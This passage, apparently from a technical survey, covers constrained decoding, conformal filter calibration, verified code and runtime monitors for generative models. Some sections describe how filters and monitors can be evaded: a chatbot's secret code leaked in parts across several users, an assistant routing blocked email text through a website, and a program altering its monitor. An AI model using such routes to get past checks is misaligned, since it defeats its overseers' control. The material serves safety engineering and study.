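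Programs that compile can still be wrong. The share of programs that passed their tests rose by an average of only 3.5% in relative terms. For Qwen2.5 32B on HumanEval, it rose from 79.6% to 81.8%. Other researchers are trying to constrain how programs behave as well. *ChopChop* (2025) checks at each step whether a program with the required meaning can still be reached, and *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) aims to generate scripts that always terminate and run without errors.

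### Filling gaps in any order

A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in any order, so a checker that reads from left to right is no use. Mündler, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars*, ask instead whether the remaining gaps can be filled to give a valid text. Take the partial C++ program

$$\texttt{int}\;\square\;\texttt{()\{}\;\square\;\texttt{2;\}}$$

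where each square is a gap. The texts that contain these fragments in this order, with anything in between, form a set that a finite automaton can recognise. A standard construction merges the automaton with the C++ grammar into a new grammar, which generates exactly the texts that both accept. If it generates at least one, such as `int main(){return 2;}`, the model's latest token stands. Otherwise the program rejects that token and the model proposes another. The merged grammar can be enormous, but their search skips at least 98% of its rules.

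In the tests, four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters wrote C++ functions. Between 11% and 41% of the outputs were valid without constraints, depending on the model, and constraints raised that range to only 19–59%. The program gave up after 100 rejected proposals, and no output could exceed 256 tokens. Generation could also reach a dead end, because the checker sets no limit on how much text a gap can hold, while the model has a fixed number of blanks left.

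When the model failed, the program could fill the gaps with a valid text that the search had already found. This raised the valid share above 99% for all four models and took a median of 0.1 seconds per output. But a text chosen only for its validity is rarely useful. For the example above, it might be `int x(){2;}`, which does nothing. With this repair, 99.2% of DreamCoder 7B's outputs were valid and 5.2% passed their tests, compared with 3.7% without constraints.

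At each denoising step, *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) samples only from outputs that an automaton accepts, which avoids rejected proposals and guarantees the constraint with little overhead. However, a finite automaton cannot match brackets nested to arbitrary depth, and according to *Lookahead-then-Verify* (2026), realistic tasks usually need grammars that can.

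### Calibrated filters

To enforce requirements that a grammar can't express, such as allowing helpful medical advice but not dangerous advice, developers use a filter that gives each finished response a risk score and blocks those above a threshold. The filter will make mistakes, but developers can limit how often by calibrating it on held-out data, meaning examples not used to train it.

The developer collects $n$ prompts from the expected use, generates a response to each, and has people label the harmful ones. For a threshold $t$, let $k(t)$ be the number of harmful responses that score below $t$ and would get through. The rule is to choose the highest $t$ for which

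$$\frac{k(t)+1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

The probability that the next response is harmful and passes the filter is then at most $\alpha$. This method is called conformal risk control, and it is related to the conformal calibration that Huang and colleagues used for their robot arm. It works for any filter if the next prompt comes from the same distribution as the other $n$, because it is then equally likely to be any of the $n+1$ cases. The extra 1 in the numerator counts the new response as a failure in advance.

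With 999 examples and a target of 1%, the threshold may let through at most nine harmful responses. The 1% is an average over possible sets of calibration examples, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold with a higher rate. A developer who wants 95% confidence in the chosen threshold can use a Clopper–Pearson bound, as for the statistical certificates described earlier. The threshold may then let through at most four.

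The guarantee, like a certificate over many prompts, is an average over prompts. If 2% of prompts concern poisons, a filter that lets through harmful answers to half of them and makes no other mistakes still meets the 1% target. The 1% is also a share of all responses, including blocked ones, so if the filter blocks 90% of responses, harmful ones could make up 10% of what users see.

Some filters score a response while the model is still writing it, so that they can stop it early. Each additional check adds another chance of a false alarm. If a filter checks a harmless response after each of 500 tokens, and each check has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, it will stop the response 39% of the time. Calibrating the filter's threshold on the highest score that each response reaches fixes this, because it turns the series of checks into a single decision. Even then, the user may read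 part of a harmful response before the filter stops it.

### Code that comes with a proof

A stronger guarantee is possible when the output is a program. The model writes the code and a formal proof that the code meets a specification. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if the model "hallucinates", because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. People need to trust only the checker, which is a small program.

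The newsletter *May June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a prototype that generates file-handling code in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The code provably avoids a common weakness that lets a request reach files outside its permitted folder. The model succeeded in one attempt, using 3,350 tokens.

The AI company Anthropic has since applied the idea on a much larger scale. Its *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), published in October with the verification company Theorem, reports that Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. These libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), on the Russian news site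 OpenNET, reports that the project automatically converted those tests into formal specifications. Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could make the program fail.

The proofs total about 180 million lines for the proof checker Rocq, or roughly 33 lines for each machine instruction. During this work, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the widely used library libexpat. OpenNET notes that the proofs do not cover errors involving multiple threads, dynamically linked code or faulty hardware.

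These theorems are about the libraries and establish nothing about Claude, which may get its next proof wrong or fail to produce one. The checker would reject a wrong proof, and the library would stay unproved. No one had to analyse the network's weights, so its size made no difference, and the same checker could accept proofs from a person or from a rival's model.

The specification still has to express what people want. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies the specification "the output is in ascending order", but it doesn't sort anything. If a model writes the specification as well as the code and the proof, the checker will accept a valid proof even if the specification is useless. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to choosing the right specification and assumptions. Anthropic's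 use of existing tests partly addresses this problem, because the libraries' maintainers had chosen the tests for another purpose, but the theorems cover only the parts of a library that those tests exercise.

Software outside the proof can fail too. Ten AI agents wrote a version of the compression library zlib and proved it correct in Lean. *Who Watches the Watchers* (kirancodes.me) reports the results of fuzz testing it. The application code had no memory errors in 105 million runs, as quoted in jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026). The tests did find two bugs outside what the proofs covered, including a buffer overflow in the runtime system that every compiled Lean program uses.

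### Limits on filters

Two theoretical papers argue that there are limits to how reliable filters for harmful content can be. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that, under cryptographic assumptions, there are language models for which no efficient external filter reliably blocks harmful content. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, infers from a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem that no finite set of guardrails withstands every adversarial prompt.

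Neither result affects a guarantee about syntax. Ball and colleagues remark that an output filter is trivial to build when harmful outputs are easy to recognise, and a parser can quickly recognise ungrammatical text from the text alone. Vassilev's argument concerns deciding which prompts a policy forbids. A grammar mask does not classify prompts, so an adversarial prompt cannot make it allow ungrammatical text. The results don't affect a proof checker either, for the similar reason that it only has to check the steps of a proof found by someone else.

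An adversarial prompt can still lead to harmful text that satisfies the grammar. In one of Bhat and colleagues' examples, a model fills in a form with a city, a number of days and a temperature unit. The grammar accepts any string as the city, so that field could contain an insult or a malicious command. The unit can only be "C" or "F", whatever the prompt.

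## How much does enforcing a requirement change what the model produces?

Enforcing a requirement removes unacceptable outputs, and it can also change how often the acceptable ones appear. Some change is unavoidable, because a planner that hits walls on 92% of its routes has to behave very differently to avoid them entirely. But two methods that enforce the same requirement can differ greatly in how much else they change.

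### The smallest possible change

The usual measure of change is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. Draw an output from the new distribution $Q$, work out how many times as likely it is under $Q$ as under the original distribution $P$, and take the natural logarithm of that ratio. The KL divergence is the average result:

$$D(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_x Q(x)\,\ln\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}.$$

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is infinite if $Q$ sometimes produces an output that has probability zero under $P$.

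Let $p$ be the satisfaction probability of the original model. Discarding the unacceptable outputs and scaling up the rest gives a distribution $P_S$, in which each acceptable output has probability $P(x)/p$. Now take any $Q$ that produces only acceptable outputs. For all of them $P(x)=p\,P_S(x)$, so

$$D(Q\,\|\,P)=D(Q\,\|\,P_S)-\ln p.$$

The first term on the right cannot be negative, so every distribution that always complies differs from the original by at least $-\ln p$. Only $P_S$ achieves this minimum. Rejection sampling produces $P_S$, so no method that always complies can change the model's output distribution less by this measure. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, treat $P_S$ as the ideal that other methods should approximate.

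The GAN that Giacomarra and colleagues trained to plan routes through a maze produced an acceptable route with probability $p=0.08$, so the floor is $-\ln 0.08$, or about 2.5. At that floor, each acceptable route becomes 12.5 times as likely as before. For a model that already complies 99.9% of the time, the floor is 0.001. If an offline proof shows that $p=1$, the model needs no change.

The floor applies to filters, masks, restricted samplers and retraining alike. Anything above it, $D(Q\,\|\,P_S)$, is distortion that a better method could avoid.

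### Why masking favours dead ends

Constrained decoding removes tokens that would make a valid text impossible, but it doesn't adjust the probabilities of the remaining tokens for how likely each is to lead to a valid text. Suppose a model writes two-token texts, starting with A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. After A, only 1% of the probability goes to second tokens that the grammar accepts, compared with 100% after B.

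| First token | Original probability | Probability of a valid text | Share after exact conditioning | Share after masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.009 | 8.3% | 90% |
| B | 0.1 | 0.100 | 91.7% | 10% |

The mask allows both first tokens because each has at least one valid ending. If the model picks A, the mask removes 99% of the probability at the second token and scales up the rest, but it never lowers the probability of A to account for what it removed. Here $p=0.109$, so the minimum KL divergence is 2.2, while masking gives 4.1.

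*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case with strings of five binary digits. The grammar accepts 00000 and any string that starts with 1, which makes 17 valid strings. If a model assigns equal probability to all five-digit strings, 00000 should make up one in 17 of its valid outputs. With masking, the model produces 00000 half the time.

### Correcting the bias

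Exact conditioning multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the unconstrained model would then complete a valid text. In the two-token example, the weights are $0.9\times0.01$ for A and $0.1\times1$ for B. For a real grammar, computing that chance means adding up the probabilities of far too many continuations.

Kim and colleagues prove that, unless P equals NP, no fast token-by-token model can match $P_S$ in every case. They consider a model that writes a puzzle followed by a guess at the solution, and a checker that accepts only correct solutions. A model that matched $P_S$ exactly would write only solvable puzzles, so its token probabilities would reveal which puzzles have solutions, which is NP-hard to determine.

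A sampler can still draw from $P_S$ by discarding some texts. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) presents CARS, a version of rejection sampling that uses each draw to make later rejections less likely. At every position in a text it has drawn, CARS uses the grammar checker to find the next tokens that could not have led to a valid text, and it subtracts their probability from all later draws. In the two-token example, CARS finds all the invalid endings of A the first time it draws a text that starts with A. After that, it draws A 8.3% of the time and rejects nothing. All accepted texts, including the first, follow $P_S$ exactly.

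Parys and colleagues tested CARS on 1,034 questions that a model had to translate into database queries. They compared it with two approximate methods. One, from *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), takes a random walk among valid texts. The other, sequential Monte Carlo, writes several texts in parallel and repeatedly replaces unpromising ones with copies of promising ones. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

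| Method | Texts drawn per question | Queries with the right result |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 1.00 | 52.5% |
| Plain rejection sampling | 2.06 | 57.6% |
| CARS | 1.11 | 57.8% |
| Random walk, 10 steps | 10 | 56.9% |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, 10 texts | 10 | 56.7% |

The scores varied by about one percentage point between runs, so only masking's score clearly differs from the others. With masking, every query was grammatical, but more queries were wrong.

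About half of the unconstrained queries in that test were already valid, so exact sampling took little computation. Generating XML files to test a program was harder. Plain rejection sampling failed to produce 100 valid files in 2,000 draws, while CARS needed 440 draws. A fuzz tester that started from the CARS files reached about 7,985 lines of the program's code, compared with 7,115 when it started from files generated with masking. On one database-testing task, CARS also failed to produce 100 valid files in 2,000 draws. CARS works poorly when errors show up late, because each rejected text then rules out only a tiny share of the possibilities. For example, a rule that concerns only the twentieth token leaves the first 19 unrestricted.

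SHIM, a method by Özgü and colleagues, avoids rejections by estimating the missing weight. It draws 1,000 unconstrained texts for a grammar and labels each as valid or invalid. It fits a small statistical model that predicts validity from the candidate token and the state of the parser and lexer, which a masking tool already tracks. Fitting takes at most five minutes. During generation, SHIM multiplies each allowed token's probability by the prediction. It never allows a token that the mask forbids, so the grammar guarantee still holds.

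On 14 grammars for logical formulas, the simpler version of SHIM had an average KL divergence from the ideal distribution of 0.04, compared with 0.16 for masking. It took 2.5 seconds per text, compared with 3.0 for masking, probably because its texts were shorter. ASAp, an older method that adjusts its probabilities after each sample, took 16.6 seconds per text. Its divergence was also worse than masking's, at 0.35, though it had only 100 samples to learn from. SHIM did better than masking on three of four database queries and worse on the fourth, the only one that combined two tables.

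These divergences probably miss part of the bias. Özgü and colleagues calculated them only over valid texts that appeared among 1,000 unconstrained samples, after rescaling each method's probabilities to sum to 1 over those texts, so any probability that a method wrongly gives to other texts is left out. They also measured the divergence in the opposite direction, $D(P_S\,\|\,Q)$, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the floor.

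*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) corrects the bias and also prevents unfinished texts. Its mask counts the tokens left and blocks any token after which no valid ending would fit. A simpler statistical model, trained to imitate the language model, estimates how likely a valid ending is, and sequential Monte Carlo corrects the errors in that estimate. The correction becomes exact only as the number of texts generated in parallel grows, and the mask works only for rules that a finite automaton can check.

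Kim and colleagues retrain the model to comply more often and then use rejection sampling on the retrained model. If $A$ is the retrained model's distribution, $A_S$ is what remains after rejection, and $r$ is the share of outputs accepted, then

$$D(P_S\,\|\,A)=D(P_S\,\|\,A_S)-\ln r.$$

Good training therefore improves both speed and accuracy. If the left-hand side is 0.5, the sampler accepts at least $e^{-0.5}$, or about 61%, of outputs, and the remaining distortion is at most 0.5. Rejection is still necessary because ordinary fine-tuning never reduces any token's probability to exactly zero.

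### A false bound for the barrier filter

A barrier filter inside a diffusion sampler moves samples instead of discarding them. Gadginmath and colleagues claim a limit on how far their filter shifts the final distribution. If $c_k$ is the size of the correction at step $k$ and $s_k$ is the standard deviation of the fresh noise, they state that

$$D(Q\,\|\,P)\;\le\;\frac12\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k \frac{c_k^2}{s_k^2}\right],$$

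where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over filtered runs.

A one-step example shows that this is false. The sampler starts at 0, the network adds nothing, and the noise $\xi$ is standard Gaussian, so the output without the filter is $\xi$. The safe set is $x\ge0$. The filter leaves positive values alone and moves negative ones to 0, the smallest correction that makes them safe.

The average of $c^2$ is 0.5, since half the samples need no correction and the squares of the rest average 1. The formula therefore gives a divergence of 0.25. But the unfiltered sampler is safe only half the time, so any filter that always complies must have a divergence of at least $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. This filter's true divergence is infinite, because half of its samples land exactly on 0, which has probability zero under a Gaussian distribution.

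The proof's error is to treat the noise $\xi_k$ as both known and random. It first assumes that $\xi_k$ is known, which makes the correction a fixed number. It then compares the filtered and unfiltered steps as two Gaussian distributions with the same spread and different centres. But if the noise is known, each step leads to a single point, not a Gaussian distribution. If the noise is still random, the correction varies with it, and the filtered step is no longer a shifted Gaussian.

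The comparison would be valid if the filter computed its correction before the noise was drawn, but the safety proof requires the correction to depend on the drawn noise. This flaw in the comparison does not affect the safety theorem.

A filter's output distribution can have an infinite KL divergence from the original even when the filter moves samples only a short distance. In the example, it moves them by 0.40 on average. Rejection sampling has a KL divergence of only 0.69, but it raises the average output from 0 to 0.80, so its Wasserstein distance from the original distribution is twice the filter's. The filter's disadvantage is that it piles samples up on the boundary. For a route planner, that could mean many routes pass as close to the wall as the rules allow.

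Gadginmath and colleagues also used the bound to argue that corrections do less harm early in sampling, when the noise is large. Without the bound, the evidence for this is an experiment in which they switched the filter off before the end of a run that placed a window in a bedroom picture. Switching it off for the last 5% of sampling made no visible difference, but switching it off for the last 30% removed the fine lines in the glass. This suggests that the final corrections were tiny, though the experiment used only one starting noise and one constraint.

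The diversity measurements don't depend on the theorem. Outside the window, the filtered bedrooms kept about 90% of the unfiltered model's diversity score, so the filter had not reduced the model to a few stock rooms. But a varied set of pictures can still contain the wrong mix. Another score, which averages 0 for two sets drawn from the same distribution, was about 0.010, with a stated error of 0.002, so the rooms did change measurably. Requiring the window makes some of that change unavoidable. Telling it apart from avoidable distortion would require a sample from $P_S$, and rejection sampling would almost never produce a picture with that exact window.

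### What certified boxes leave out

Certified guidance keeps the original relative likelihoods of latent inputs inside the boxes where it has proved that the requirement holds. Even a single tiny box would preserve these relative likelihoods, so preserving them doesn't ensure that the new distribution captures the original one, contrary to what Giacomarra and colleagues say.

The new latent distribution is the original Gaussian restricted to the boxes. By the same calculation as before, its KL divergence from the original is $-\ln$ of the boxes' total probability. Giacomarra and colleagues do not report how wide the boxes became. As an illustration, suppose a box reaches a half-width of 0.1. A Gaussian coordinate falls between −0.1 and 0.1 about 8% of the time, so in the maze planner's 24 dimensions a box around the origin has probability

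$$0.0797^{24}\approx 4\times10^{-27},$$

which is less than $e^{-60}$. A box of the same size anywhere else has even less. The maze experiment allowed at most 20 boxes, so together they would hold less than $10^{-25}$ of the probability, and the KL divergence would be at least 57. The floor for this planner is 2.5.

The conclusion does not depend much on the assumed width. A box with a half-width of 0.5 still contains only about one ten-billionth of the probability. A single central box would need a half-width of about 1.65 to contain 8%, the share of latent inputs that give acceptable routes.

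Routes may lose much less variety than latent inputs do, because many latent inputs can lead to nearly the same route. A few boxes might cover the main ways through the maze. Giacomarra and colleagues judge from plots that the certified GAN routes have good variety.

Another comparison uses log-likelihood, the logarithm of the original Gaussian density at each latent input. For the maze GAN, 200 certified samples had a total of −7,063, close to the −6,729 of acceptable samples from the original model. Samples from gradient guidance were much less likely, at −8,956. This shows that the boxes lie in fairly ordinary parts of the latent space, but not how much of that space they cover. A sampler that always returned the same ordinary latent input would score just as well, even though it would produce only one route.

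The definition of KL divergence shows what is missing:

$$D(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_Q[\ln Q]-\mathbb{E}_Q[\ln P].$$

The log-likelihoods give only the second average, about −35 per certified sample. The first average measures how tightly the new sampler concentrates its draws. It would be about 36 for 20 equally likely boxes of half-width 0.1, making the total divergence about 71.

A more direct test would be to collect acceptable routes from the original GAN by rejection sampling and count how many have a certified route nearby. This would take very little time because the GAN generates routes quickly.

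## When is an offline proof needed, and when is a runtime check enough?

Whether a requirement needs an offline proof or only a runtime check depends mainly on what must be observed to detect a violation. You can tell whether a finished route touches a wall by looking at that route alone, so a program can check each route and discard the bad ones. Judging whether a model treats similar loan applicants alike requires comparing at least two decisions. Even when one output is enough to judge, a runtime check works only if it can stop the output in time and a safe alternative exists.

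### What a monitor can enforce within one run

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a program can enforce by watching another program run and halting it just before it breaks one. Such a monitor has access only to the steps taken so far in the current run. It has no information about future steps, or about what the program would have done in other runs. Schneider shows that it can therefore enforce only rules with three features:

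- Each run passes or fails on its own, whatever happens in other runs.
- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair the breach.
- Every breach shows up after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call such rules safety properties. In one of Schneider's examples, a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to remember whether the program has read a file. If the program tries to send, read, calculate and send again, the monitor allows the first three steps and halts the program before the fourth. A grammar mask works the same way, with tokens as the steps.

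A requirement that something eventually happen is not a safety property. If a robot must eventually reach its goal, no unfinished run breaks the rule, because the robot might still get there. In Schneider's example, a customer pays for a service. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else until the seller delivers, but it cannot make the seller deliver. Monitors that can insert actions of their own can enforce somewhat more.

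Planners that generate a whole route before the robot moves avoid this difficulty. The check covers the complete plan, including whether it ends at the goal. Rejection sampling can therefore enforce "eventually reach the goal" for the plan, but it cannot ensure that the robot carries the plan out.

### Requirements that compare runs

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) extends the theory to requirements on a system's whole set of possible runs, called hyperproperties. One of its examples is a secret split into several shares, where the system's runs, taken together, must never reveal all the shares. Suppose a support chatbot has been given the access code "blue-7-fox", and a filter blocks any conversation that contains the whole code. If three users each extract a different part, every conversation passes the filter, but the conversations together reveal the code.

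Another example is noninterference, which requires that secret activity has no effect on what the public can see. Nobody can tell from a chatbot's "yes" to a harmless question whether it leaked a secret. That depends on what the chatbot would have answered had the secret been different, and that run never took place. Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent leaks actually enforce a stricter rule that guarantees there are none. The ban on sending messages after reading a file can be such a rule, but it also blocks many harmless messages.

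Robustness and equal treatment also compare runs, as does a limit on the failure rate, which concerns every output the model could produce. Suppose the limit is 1% and a monitor records three failures in 100 outputs. A model that fails exactly 1% of the time would produce three or more failures in about 8% of such batches, so three failures are not enough to conclude that the model exceeds the limit. But if a program can recognise each failure, a filter can block them all, and proving a limit on the rate may be unnecessary. The proof is then useful for predicting how often the filter will have to act, or where nobody can rely on a filter.

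Filters can also break a hyperproperty that the unfiltered model satisfied. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that unpredictably outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is. If someone removes the first two options, the output always equals the secret and so leaks it. By contrast, removing runs never breaks a rule that applies to each run separately.

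A runtime filter can also undermine equal treatment. Suppose a model gives helpful answers to 90% of questions in each of two dialects, and a toxicity filter wrongly blocks 1% of the helpful answers in one dialect and 20% in the other. Users then get helpful answers to 89% of questions in the first dialect and 72% in the second. A proof that the system treats both dialects equally therefore has to include the filter.

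Clarkson and Schneider show how to prove many of these requirements offline. If $k$ runs are always enough to expose a violation, a verifier can analyse $k$ copies of the system side by side as if they were one system. For robustness, $k$ is 2. The verifier joins two copies of a network $f$ and tries to prove

$$|x-x'|\le\varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; |f(x)-f(x')|\le\delta.$$

This makes verification harder. One copy with 50 uncertain neurons has up to $2^{50}$ combinations of signs, so a pair has up to $2^{100}$. The method also works only for a fixed $k$, so it does not cover a rule about secrets split into any number of shares.

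### Monitors that remember earlier runs

A monitor can compare runs if it keeps a record of them. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) presents Clemont, a tool that stores every decision a classifier makes and checks each new one against past decisions, looking for similar inputs that received a different output. Clemont does not analyse the network, so the network's size does not matter. In tests with image classifiers of more than 350 million parameters, it took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per decision.

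The offline verifier α,β-CROWN has settled robustness problems involving small changes to a single picture for a classifier with 138 million parameters. For such problems, Gupta and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic when they report that offline verifiers usually fail on networks with more than 1,000 neurons. Proving robustness for every pair of similar inputs is much harder.

One inconsistent pair proves that a classifier is not robust everywhere, but a record without any such pairs does not prove robustness, because the inputs that would expose the problem may never have arrived. Gupta and colleagues argue that the record is what matters in practice, since it covers the inputs that people submitted. But an applicant who was refused may want to know how the model would have treated someone similar who never applied, which the record does not show.

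Clemont raises an alarm and leaves the response to people. Enforcing consistency automatically can be impossible. Suppose applicants whose incomes differ by at most \$1,000 must receive the same answer. A bank refuses someone who earns \$30,000 and approves someone who earns \$31,500, which the rule allows. The next applicant earns \$30,800, within \$1,000 of both, so either answer breaks the rule. If any income is possible, only a model whose answer never depends on income can always satisfy this rule, so an offline proof would fail for every other model. A usable rule has to allow exceptions near the boundary between approval and refusal.

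This type of monitor also needs memory to store the runs it has seen, and it must keep rechecking the growing collection, as *The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2021) explains. In *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2018), Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues save memory by storing the shared beginnings of runs only once.

A monitor cannot check some requirements, however much it stores. Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa (2025), in *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces*, discuss a rule that every run must look, to an outsider, like some run that began in a public state. If a monitor observes a secret run with no public match, it cannot report a violation, because a match might appear later. It can never confirm compliance either, because a later run might have no match. They therefore give the monitor a function that constructs every run that could begin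 in a public state, and possibly some that could not. If none of these matches the secret run, the system has certainly broken the rule. Offline analysis must first establish that the function leaves out no run that could begin in a public state.

### Keeping running totals fair

Requirements about totals are easier to enforce, because a monitor only has to keep a few counts. *Fairness Shields* (2024) describes shields, which are programs that override individual decisions so that a group-level measure of fairness is within its limits at the end of a known period. The guarantee covers every run, and the shields intervene as little as they can.

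Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Energy Shields for Fairness*, intervene more gradually. In their main example, companies A and B bid equally for advertising space, so each should get about half of it. A simple shield would do nothing until A's share was about to leave the range from 0.4 to 0.6, and would then override every offending choice. An energy shield overrides choices at random, with a probability $\zeta$ that grows as the share $\mu$ moves away from 0.5. If the system picks A with probability $p$ and A already has more than half, A gets the next slot with probability

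$$p\,(1-\zeta(\mu)).$$

Suppose $p=0.7$ and the designer sets $\zeta(0.55)=3/14$. When A's share is 0.55, A gets the next slot with probability $0.7\times 11/14=0.55$, so the share settles at that value. The shield overrides about 15% of all decisions.

Cano and colleagues prove that the share stays in the permitted range with high probability after an initial period and approaches its long-run target. The strongest version of the guarantee assumes that $p$ stays fixed, but retraining the system might change it. The shield balances only the totals, so it can still treat two similar people differently.

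### When users can remove the filter

A company that serves a model from its own computers can filter every response, but users can remove the filter once the weights are public. Wadhwa and colleagues therefore suggest that the document published with a model could state a certified share of risky prompts, which anyone adopting the model could recompute.

An honest adopter can use such a certificate to learn what the published model does. It does not protect against an attacker who fine-tunes the model or changes its sampling settings, because it no longer applies after either change.

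When users want the requirement to hold, as many do, a runtime check works as well for open-weight models as for closed ones. A programmer who needs code that compiles, for example, can run a type checker on the output of any downloaded model and has no reason to remove it.

### When outputs act before a check can finish

A runtime check for a moving robot arm has to keep up with the arm, whereas a generated picture can be held on a server until its check finishes. The safety program that Römer and colleagues tested runs up to a thousand times a second, which leaves one millisecond per check. Each check took 0.20 milliseconds on average, compared with 0.64 for a conventional barrier filter. Planning a smooth path took about 5 milliseconds, but this happens only when the model produces a new series of movements. These times are averages, so a full real-time guarantee also requires a limit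 on how long the slowest check can take.

Schneider points out that a monitor cannot enforce some safety properties by halting the program. "Nobody waits more than ten seconds" is one example, because time keeps passing after the program halts. "Nobody waits more than ten steps" is enforceable, because a halted program takes no more steps.

The monitor must also control every route by which an output can take effect. To stop a program from sending messages, an engineer has to identify every way it could send one, and Schneider warns that some may be deeply hidden. Blocking an assistant's email function does little if the assistant can post the same text to a website. The program must also be unable to alter the monitor. An engineer who cannot meet these conditions must instead delay the action until a check has finished, withhold the ability to take it, or prove beforehand that the model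 never takes it wrongly.

### When stopping is not safe

A filter can usually refuse to show a picture without hurting anyone, but shutting down a physical machine can be dangerous. For example, a drone falls if its motors are switched off. A filter for a physical machine therefore needs a fallback that is safe from every state in which the filter might use it, and the fallback's safety needs its own proof.

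Control engineers have a standard design for this, called the Simplex architecture. A complex, unverified controller normally runs the machine, with a simple, verified controller as a backup. A small switching program hands control to the backup before the machine reaches a state it cannot recover from.

Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at no more than 2 metres per second, can brake at 4 metres per second squared, and runs the switching program every 0.1 seconds. Its longest stopping distance is

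$$\frac{v^2}{2a}=\frac{2^2}{2\times4}=0.5\text{ metres}.$$

The robot can travel another 0.2 metres before the next check, so the switching program must start braking whenever the wall is less than 0.7 metres away. If the wall is at least 0.7 metres away, it will be at least 0.5 metres away at the next check, which leaves enough room to stop. This holds however badly the complex controller behaves. A filter that checked only the next position would be unsafe, because a robot 0.3 metres from the wall would still be clear of it at the next position but could no longer stop in time.

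Römer and colleagues apply the same principle with their verified braking motions. For tasks that allow gentle contact, they limit the contact energy to 0.265 joules for a hand that can move away, 0.014 joules for a hand that the arm could trap, and 0.001 joules for contact near an eye.

The diffusion policy was also designed to work with the fallback. It receives camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so slowing the arm does not give it unfamiliar inputs. In simulated tasks with a moving obstacle, the policy succeeded in 70% of runs with the filter off and in 69% or 72% with it on, depending on whether the rules allowed gentle contact. With a barrier filter that pushed the arm off its path, the policy succeeded in 4% of runs.

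The real arm had no violations in 120 test runs, 30 in each of four settings. Those runs alone show only that, with 95% confidence, at most about 2.5% of runs would have a violation. The stronger claim comes from the proof about braking.

### When an offline proof pays for itself

Where both approaches are possible, the choice may depend on speed. For the GAN planners that Giacomarra and colleagues certified, rejection sampling takes about 3 seconds to produce 200 acceptable routes, while the certified sampler takes about 0.5 seconds.

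They do not report how many verifier calls each box of latent inputs needed. Assume ten 2-minute calls for each of 20 boxes, the most they allowed. The offline work then takes

$$20\times10\times120 = 24{,}000\text{ seconds},$$

or nearly seven hours. The number of routes needed to recover that time is

$$\frac{24{,}000}{2.5}\times200 = 1.92\text{ million}.$$

An offline proof for the diffusion planner would take 100 hours, with ten two-hour calls for each of five boxes. It would save 13 seconds per 200 routes, so the planner would have to produce about 5.5 million routes before the time saved equaled the time spent on the proof.

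Each certificate covers one starting position, and a robot requesting one route a second from that position would take 22 days to request 1.9 million routes. For a robot that keeps moving to new positions, the proof would probably never save as much computing time as it took to produce.

Several changes to the assumptions would move the break-even point:

- With the step size Giacomarra and colleagues used, ten calls widen a box to only about 0.05 on each side of its centre. Reaching 0.1 would take about 20 calls and double the break-even point.
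- Twenty computers could work on the boxes at once and finish in 20 minutes. Measured by waiting time, the break-even point would fall to 96,000 routes, though the total amount of computing would be the same.
- If acceptable routes were ten times rarer, rejection sampling would take about 30 seconds per 200, and the proof would pay for itself after about 163,000 routes.
- If each check took a full second, a planner with a satisfaction probability of 0.08 would spend 12.5 seconds on checks per accepted route. Avoiding those checks would recover the offline cost after about 1,900 routes.

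The last case favours offline proof less than it seems to, because a check that takes a second is probably a detailed simulation, and the verifier would need a version of that simulation that it can propagate bounds through.

The calculation also doesn't account for the variety that may be lost by using the certified boxes. But the certified sampler always succeeds on its first draw, which can matter more than average speed if the robot has a deadline.

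### Combining proofs with checks

The certified boxes could also serve as a fallback for rejection sampling. With a cap of 50 draws, the maze planner finds no acceptable route about 1.5% of the time. In those cases it could draw one from a certified box. Every request would then get an acceptable route within 51 draws, and at least 98% of routes would keep the original mix. Each starting position would need only one box, so the offline work for each could take minutes instead of hours.

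In many combined designs, the proof covers a small component and the large generator stays unverified. Römer and colleagues prove their braking method safe but leave the diffusion policy unverified. Cano and colleagues prove theorems about the shield, and need to know only how often the decision system makes each choice. Bhat and colleagues take the same approach to text by verifying a grammar checker in Lean. In each case, a larger generator can replace the current one without a new proof, provided that the existing proof's assumptions still hold.

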